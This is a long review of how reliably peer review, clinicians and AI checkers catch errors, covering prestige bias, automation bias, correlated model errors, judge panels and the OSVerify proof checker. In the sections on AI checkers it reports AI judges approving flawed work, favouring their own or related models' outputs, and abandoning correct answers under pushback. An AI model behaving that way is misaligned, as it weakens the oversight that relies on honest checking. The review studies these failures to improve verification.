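Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took 12 published articles from prestigious American psychology departments and replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the articles had already been published. Nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

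However, these journals rejected 80% of all submissions. At that rate, they would reject at least eight of nine papers 44% of the time by chance. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under their real authors' names, so their result could reflect either prejudice against unknown institutions or disagreement among referees, as with the NeurIPS committees. If the flaws were real, the first referees had missed them.

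*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a larger experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to account for a paper's quality. After this adjustment, the odds of a favourable score from a reviewer who saw the names were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times for top universities and 2.10 times for top companies. An odds multiplier of 2.10 would raise a 30% chance of a favourable score to 47%.

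Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a weakness in the method behind the WSDM finding. Blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely, so their scores were a noisy measure of quality. If top companies submit better papers, noisy scores capture only part of the difference, and the rest looks like favouritism. In simulations without bias, the test could still report bias at least half the time, although its false-alarm rate was supposed to be 5%. Reviewers had also chosen which papers to bid for, and those who saw authors' names bid more often for papers from top institutions. Stelmakh and colleagues did not try to establish whether the WSDM finding was false.

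Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided both problems by using a single paper and assigning the names at random. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. For the main comparison, the invitation named nobody, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. These three groups returned 313 reports:

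| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

The name also affected whether reviewers agreed that the data supported the conclusions, a judgment close to error checking. About a fifth agreed when they saw Inoua's name, just over a third when they saw no name, and more than half when they saw Smith's.

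This is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, though it comes from one paper and an exceptionally famous author. Nobody knows which recommendation was right, so the reviewers who saw no name may have been too harsh, or those who saw Smith's name too lenient. The penalty for being unknown is less certain than the advantage of being famous. When the invitation itself named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were milder, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

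Other experiments have had mixed results. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017), a preprint on the WSDM study, summarises two of them. Okike and colleagues sent reviewers a fabricated orthopaedics paper under the names of two past presidents of the field's American academy, and reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable. Rebecca Blank randomised 1,498 economics submissions and found no significant effect for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but authors at mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were.

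All these experiments measured reviewers' recommendations or ratings, not the number of errors they found. The 1998 *BMJ* trial by Godlee and colleagues did count errors, and hiding the authors' identities from reviewers made no difference to how many they found. A famous name may therefore have more effect on how seriously reviewers take an error than on whether they notice it.

### Experts who follow wrong advice from a machine

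Psychologists call uncritical acceptance of a machine's output automation bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the evidence from medicine, including a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard diagnostic categories after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category:

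| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists. The researchers also invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a working system's would be. Even so, very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

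Expertise gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%.

An AI system can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers the AI had missed. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a referee may check a paper's statistics less carefully after reading an AI review that contains no objections to them.

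People do not seem to trust machines more than other sources of advice. In another study that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Experts also do not always defer to a source that is usually right. In a trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, so they evidently made little use of it.

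Sánchez suggests that what matters is how easily someone can check the advice. A radiologist can look again at a spot the AI marked on an image, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes almost as much reasoning as reaching one independently. No study in the review tested this explanation directly, but it would apply equally to an AI-written proof.

Time pressure seems to make wrong advice more damaging without making people follow it more often. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. This rate did not rise under time pressure, but the experts' final answers were further from the truth. On average, they gave the AI's estimate nearly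 as much weight as their own. That is sensible if the two estimates are independent and about equally accurate, but the experts gave the AI's more weight under time pressure, when they had less chance to judge whether it was reliable.

### People checking answers from language models

In the studies so far, most of the advice was a category, a mark on an image or a number. A language model can also give reasons and cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such advice on 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw a language model's answer with excerpts from medical literature, judged whether the excerpts supported that answer, and could change their own.

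The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 23 of 736 decisions (3%), mainly because the model seldom contradicted a right answer with a wrong one. In the 48 cases where it did, the physicians gave up their right answer 17 times (35%).

When physicians thought that none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only eight of 23. The samples are small, and a physician who already found an answer persuasive may have been readier to see support for it. But the result is worrying for anyone who hopes that citations will guard against a model's errors, because these physicians looked at the evidence and still often gave up right answers.

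The same study shows how the choice of denominator can make reports of harm vary so much. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists followed an AI error and did worse as a result in just 0.2% of observations. That low rate is encouraging for the system, but the denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right, so the rate doesn't measure how often the pathologists resisted when the AI was wrong.

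Training has not solved the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, but half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other physicians' after adjustment. Consulting the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so. The trial had no untrained physicians, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

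In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions higher when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was low (5.6). They were almost as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. Neither of the two kinds of explanation tested changed this.

Explanations can also increase agreement without improving judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Neither result separates an explanation's length from its content, so it is unclear whether people defer to long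 explanations because they are long.

### AI checkers that approve too much

Language models are often better at recognising good work than bad. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the 14 models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

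The table shows what these rates mean for someone who relies on the judges. The last column is calculated from the 7.5% share of invalid feedback.

| Judge | Valid feedback passed | Invalid feedback caught | Invalid share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Model with rates of 96% and 25% | 96% | 25% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 4.3% |
| Panel of 14, any four can reject | 95.5% | 30.9% | 5.5% |

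The model in the second row would be right 90.7% of the time, less often than if it approved everything (92.5%). A majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four models veto a piece of feedback worked better, but Jain and colleagues chose four using the same human verdicts, so the rule might do less well on new material.

The models may have failed to see the errors, so a low detection rate does not prove that they deferred. The newest models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. More recent AI reviewers found most planted errors in several tests when asked to look for faults, but those tests used papers rather than feedback on code.

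Other work suggests that some AI judges, at least older ones, lean towards accepting answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated how often judges call an answer correct when they are not applying the criteria properly. The estimate was 99% for Llama 2 70B and 87% for Mistral 7B, but only 19% for JudgeLM-7B, so not every model leans this way.

AI judges also respond to features unrelated to correctness, though stronger models do so less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers and swapped the order in which judges saw them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bias from padding was 0.547 for a small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for stronger MiniMax models. Swapping the order changed 32% of the Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12–15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts.

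Models used as judges can also overrate their own outputs and those of related models, according to two earlier studies cited in *LEXam* (2025), a test of legal reasoning. This is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may deserve the higher ratings. This bias matters most when an author uses the same model to write a paper and to review it.

A checker can also find an error and then back down. In a 2023 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, ten models answered classification questions and then faced a challenge such as "Are you sure?" They changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell. Those models are now old, and they were defending their own answers, not criticisms of someone else's. In more recent debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI judges who were alone in having the right answer sometimes gave it up when the rest of the panel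 disagreed. Backing down is correct when the objection is sound, as when Gemini 3.5 Flash conceded the gap in the 1992 economics proof. A useful test would therefore measure how often a checker accepts good objections as well as how often it resists bad ones.

### What the remedies achieve

Hiding authors' names from reviewers is the best-tested remedy. It clearly changed recommendations in Huber's experiment, and the WSDM conference adopted it for all papers from 2018. The American Economic Association abandoned it in 2011, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain. Famous authors are the hardest to keep anonymous. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that could identify 40–50% of anonymous authors, and 80% of those with at least 100 earlier papers.

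Voluntary anonymity has a related weakness, which is that prestigious authors can choose to keep their names on. The Living Library's *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* summarises a study of 156,015 submissions to physics journals whose publisher encouraged authors to remove their names. The more prestigious authors were less likely to do so. First Proof's editors avoided this problem by replacing the names of AI systems with random animal names. But a model that recognises its own style could still favour its own work.

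Hiding an answer's stated confidence has had much less testing. The nearest evidence concerns the opposite approach, showing people where the AI is unsure. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. Deleting phrases such as "it is well known that" might work better, but a persuasive argument would remain persuasive without them.

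A more promising approach is to have other models rate the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group. The trial cannot show which cue helped, or whether the physicians became more critical or just deferred to the traffic light, which would have been green if the three models had shared ChatGPT's error.

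Requiring a verdict before showing the AI's answer is easy to arrange, but it does not stop people from changing a right answer. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first, and they still gave up 35% of their right answers when the model was wrong. The study had no comparison group who saw the model's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first made physicians less likely to switch. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. The clearer benefit of a first verdict is that it leaves a record. An editor can see when a referee dropped an objection after reading an AI review, and ask why.

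Asking for the strongest fault instead of an overall opinion should make approval harder, because a checker can't finish by saying that the work looks sound. No experiment described here has compared the two requests, and the closest result is discouraging. When Jiang and colleagues told AI reviewers to look for fabrication, the reviewers flagged more papers but also accepted more of them. Asking for faults can also lead checkers to invent them, and people may discount faults found on request, as they do a devil's advocate's objections. Someone other than the checker should therefore decide whether the fault is real before the paper can pass, as in a red team.

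## Whether checkers share the author's mistakes

A checker that doesn't defer to anyone can still miss an error it would have made itself. A second checker therefore helps only if it makes mistakes on different items than the author and the first checker do.

### The chance that two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two checkers each have a miss rate of *m*. If their misses were independent, both would miss a given error with probability *m*². To allow for dependence, score each checker 1 for an error it misses and 0 for an error it finds. Each score then has an average of *m* and a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss, minus *m*². The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the variance:

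*r* = (chance that both miss − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

Rearranging this gives:

chance that both miss = *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*)

The table shows the result for two checkers who each miss 30% of errors.

| Correlation | Both miss | Second checker's detection rate on errors the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 28% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

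The last column equals (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*). At a correlation of 0.4, the second checker still finds 70% of all errors, but only 42% of those the first checker missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a version for checkers with different error rates, *p* and *q*:

chance that both err = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The chance that two checkers both err on the same item can't exceed the lower of their error rates. If the rates are 10% and 5%, both err on 0.5% of items when their errors are independent and on 5% at worst.

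The formula also works for an author and a checker, where *p* is the chance that the author believes a false claim and *q* is the chance that the checker would. If a model reviewed its own paper and still believed everything it had believed while writing, *r* would be 1 and the review would find nothing.

Checkers can have correlated misses even if they have no training or opinions in common, because some errors are harder to find than others. In the earlier example, each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 15% chance of finding each of six hard ones. If two such reviewers never communicate, neither will find 53.5% of the errors on average, compared with 49% if they had the same 30% chance of finding every error, so their misses have a correlation of about 0.21.

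### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often have several AI judges vote, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. The average of *n* independent votes, each with variance *v*, has a variance of *v*/*n*. If every pair of votes has correlation *r*, the variance rises to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. A smaller panel of independent judges would have the same variance, and its size is the effective number of votes:

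effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If nine judges are worth only two votes, then 1 + 8*r* = 4.5, so *r* is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/*r*, or about 2.3 votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,000 items where judges chose the better of two answers, the average correlation between judges was 0.440, and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for nine independent judges.

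The panel did little better on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where its nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% expected from independent judges.

Kohli tried several ways of making the judges less alike. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the possible answers and adding randomness made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. A panel with only the best judge from each company was worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

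More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, excluding one unstable method. Some counting methods assume that the judges are independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that this assumption can reverse a correct verdict. Their own method, which models the dependence, did better than the usual ones on three real datasets, but it is still limited to the information the judges provide.

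### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some proposed making software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

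The students worked separately from the same specification, and every version they wrote passed more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two versions failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed. The students tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs among 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face,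 with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of *r*. Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two people might well choose the same one. Whatever the cause, a checker that believes the author's wrong answer will confirm it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

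Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they had the same developer, the same underlying design or similar sizes. But even among models without these links, the more accurate ones had more errors in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Its measure corrects for the agreement that two models' accuracy alone would produce.

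More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so this trend doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get past a pair of checkers. If each checker's miss rate fell from 30% to 10% while the correlation between their misses rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the share of errors that both miss would fall from 13.2% to 6.4%. But the second check would become less useful, because the second checker would catch only 36% of the errors that the first missed, down from 56%.

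Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Llama was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version of the test. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't remove the bias if that model makes similar mistakes.

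A common remedy is to use a checker from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps with 15 models from five families. They applied a simple classifier to each model's internal activity to judge whether the model accepted a claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

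The formula shows why the effect is small. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both miss an error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both miss rates to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces that chance to 6.8%. An editor should therefore not accept a much weaker checker just because another company made it.

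### What pooling finds and what it costs

Voting requires most of the panel to be right. Pooling can work well even when voting does not, because any checker can raise an objection. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Litvak found that pooling results from different systems caught many more errors. The best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewers raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems rather than from repeated attempts.

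The same result shows that the systems' misses were strongly correlated. If they had been independent, the chance of all 11 systems missing a given error would be the product of their miss rates, about 0.015%. Between them, the systems would then almost certainly have found all 100 errors, but they all missed seven. All seven were omissions, so the systems probably shared a weakness, and a twelfth system that reads papers in the same way might well have missed the same errors.

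Pooling also produces a lot to read. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 39 for every planted error they caught. Many of these were presumably repeats, and some may have pointed to real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to sort through them. False positives add up as detections do. If nine checkers each independently flagged 10% of correct claims as wrong, together they would flag 61% of them.

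The correlation between pairs of checkers isn't enough to predict how many errors a whole panel will miss. Suppose a paper has four equally common kinds of error and three checkers, each of which misses two kinds:

| Kind of error | Checkers who miss it, panel A | Checkers who miss it, panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | All three |
| 2 | First and third | First only |
| 3 | Second and third | Second only |
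| 4 | None | Third only |

In both panels, each checker misses half of the errors, and any two checkers' misses are uncorrelated. But when members pool their findings, panel A finds every error, while panel B misses a quarter of them.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The number of problems is small, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the failures. Still, it is safer to measure how often the whole panel fails than to calculate it from pairs.

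*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study in which 45 scientists rated reviews, seems at first to contradict Litvak's result. The study counted two criticisms as overlapping if they made the same complaint about the same part of a paper. When the researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, 21% of the pairs overlapped, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. They therefore warned that an all-AI panel would probably have less diverse perspectives.

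Part of this sevenfold gap comes from the length of the reviews. AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while humans averaged 8.8. Two AI reviews of average length contain about 18 pairs of criticisms, and 21% of those is nearly four overlaps. Two human reviews contain about 77 pairs, and 3% of those is two or three overlaps. If no criticism overlapped with more than one other, two AI reviewers would share most of their criticisms and two humans about a quarter. By that measure, AI reviewers still repeat one another much more than humans do, but the difference is closer to threefold.

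In this study, as in Litvak's test, pooling AI reviewers helped, but less than it would have if they had been independent. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that human reviewers had raised, and three together raised 46.3%. Three independent reviewers with the same individual coverage would have raised about 61%. The limit of five criticisms probably increased the overlap, because each model left out its less obvious objections. Litvak's systems had no such limit, and GPT-5.5 made about 70 comments per paper in one of its two settings.

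Low overlap between human reviewers' comments doesn't prove that the reviewers share few blind spots. An error that every reviewer misses appears in none of the reviews, so it doesn't affect the measured overlap. Reviewers' comments can also differ because they request different extra experiments, which has little to do with finding errors.

### A different task for the same model

Instead of adding more models, a developer can give the same model a different task. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, did this with OSVerify, a system for checking mathematical proofs. It divides the work between a proposer, which looks for possible errors, and a validator, which decides whether each one is real:

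1. The proposer splits the proof in two, then usually splits each half again.
2. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, with the full text always available.
3. The validator receives one proposed error at a time and classes it as not real, minor or serious. It does this 16 times for each proposed error.
4. The system rejects the proof if the validator classes any one error as serious often enough.

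The proposer can raise many doubtful objections because the validator will dismiss most of the bad ones. This deals with the main drawback of pooling, which is that someone has to sort real errors from false alarms.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote in which the same model judged the whole proof 16 times. They used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate the case where problems are too hard for the checker to solve reliably. Each method was allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected.

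| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

With the same budget of about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution, voting rejected 41.4% of the invalid Putnam solutions and OSVerify rejected 86.2%, so extra computing does not explain the difference. More votes soon stopped helping, because a model that overlooks an error when it reads a whole proof tends to overlook it again. The same model was much better at judging an error once the proposer had pointed to it.

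These rates may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the same proofs they reported results on. The First Proof set also had only 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allowed one wrong rejection. Even so, the advantage over voting was large on all three sets.

The researchers then used OSVerify with stronger models on current research. It found a mathematical mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that the company's internal model had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. This shows that an AI company's own checks can miss errors that another procedure finds, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the preprints contained.

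A proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years, provides a closer comparison. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that 12 rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. If each round had an independent 30% chance of finding the error, all 12 would miss it only 1.4% of the time.

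Liu describes a similar case in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

Liu helped develop OSVerify and co-wrote the Manin proof. Successes like these are also more likely to be reported than failures, and a thirteenth ordinary review might also have found the error. The controlled comparison with voting is therefore better evidence than these two cases, though they suggest that its result also holds for stronger models and research papers.

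Other tests support changing what the checker does. Claude Code found far more numerical errors when its instructions led it to write checking scripts. By contrast, Kohli's rewordings left the judges with the same task and did not make their votes more independent. Checkers might catch more omissions if they first listed what a paper of a given type must report, then read the paper looking for each item.

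Giving a model a new task does not remove all its blind spots. OSVerify's proposer and validator ran on the same model in these tests, so an error can go undetected if the model accepts the false claim even when directed to it. Without special training, the system still passed 42% of the invalid First Proof solutions.

### Blind spots that human experts share

The same test can show whether two human experts miss the same errors more often than their individual miss rates predict. Kohli's data give a partial answer. On the language tests, a panel of ten human annotators was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.17, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI judges on the same tests.

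However, the right answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A mistake that most people make would therefore count as correct, and an AI judge that avoided it would count as wrong. The comparison can show that people make different mistakes, but it can't detect an assumption that nearly all of them share.

Peer review is worst at catching errors that follow from an assumption the whole field shares. If every specialist accepts the same false premise, their correlation on the resulting errors is 1, and ten referees are no more likely to catch those errors than one. Examples include the 19th-century belief in the aether and, on a smaller scale, the reliance on averages that Kahneman and Killingsworth shared.

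Mathematicians have milder blind spots of this kind. For example, some theorems in the *Annals of Mathematics* are missing assumptions, mostly trivial ones. If one expert fills in such an assumption without noticing, a second expert will often do the same.

An AI reviewer may share a field's mistakes because it has learned from the field's published papers. In the study with 45 scientists, one AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about the same as the 25.8% that another human raised. But 26% of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. This suggests that an AI reviewer can add to a human panel's review, although the scientists would have judged its points by their own field's assumptions.

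People from neighbouring fields may be better able to question a premise that specialists take for granted. They will also raise more false objections, as GPT-5.2 did when it criticised a particle-physics paper for following the field's normal practice on releasing data. A specialist can dismiss such objections quickly, but might dismiss a correct one just as quickly if it challenges something the whole field believes. The outsider then needs to propose a test that would show which of them is right, as in an adversarial collaboration.

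## How to estimate the errors that remain after checking

Software engineers have worked on estimating the errors that remain after checking since the 1970s, because they have to decide whether a program or design needs another inspection. Two of their methods, planting errors and comparing what different checkers find, also work for papers. A third method is to audit something with a definite answer, such as whether a cited work exists.

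### Planted errors and natural ones

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) trace the first method to Mills, who proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. Suppose testers find 35 of 50 planted defects, or 70%. If they also find 21 real defects, those should be about 70% of the real ones, so there were about 30 and about nine remain.

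This works only if real defects are as easy to find as planted ones. If testers find 35% of real defects, the same 21 finds mean that there were 60 real defects and 39 remain. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find.

Planted errors in papers raise the same doubt. Litvak spread errors evenly across categories because nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 90% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions. Its detection rate is 55% on an even mix, but 34% if real papers contain four omissions for every wrong number. Litvak considered correcting for this by scaling up the number of errors reported of each kind. If systems catch only 10% of one kind, the estimate would be ten times the number they report. This can't work for a kind of error they never catch, because they report none to scale up.

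Nguyen and colleagues point out another possible bias. Language models wrote and screened the study's planted errors, so these may be the kinds of errors that language models detect. The AI reviewers' scores could then overstate how well they catch the errors that experts care about most.

### Errors that authors have admitted

Researchers can avoid these problems by testing reviewers on real errors. To build the SPOT benchmark, described in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv or that readers had criticised on PubPeer. They kept an error only if the authors had acknowledged it and a reader could detect it from the paper alone. This left 91 errors in 83 papers; 59 of the errors had led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

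The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. The second figure slightly understates the share of objections that were correct, because it counts all the others as false. Experts who examined the models' objections to a few of the papers found one real error, a wrong unit, that was not among the known errors. Performance depended heavily on the kind of error. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of those images.

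The same model, OpenAI's o3, did much better in a test that Zhang and Abernethy (2025) reported in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*. They used 245 papers withdrawn from arXiv, mostly in mathematics and physics, and let each model report up to five problems per paper. When o3 read the PDFs, it identified the authors' admitted error in 48.2% of the papers. The rate was 50.6% when it mainly read the LaTeX source.

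Those figures depend on which judges decide what counts as a match. Zhang and Abernethy required two AI judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to agree. If Gemini had been the only judge, o3's score on the PDFs would have been 80.4%. Gemini sometimes accepted matches too readily. In one case, a paper's authors had admitted an error in equation 13 and the checker had objected to an unnumbered equation, but Gemini judged it "extremely likely" that the two were the same.

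These 2025 results are out of date. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading. Google's tool found 89.7% using the same model, but it divides the paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones.

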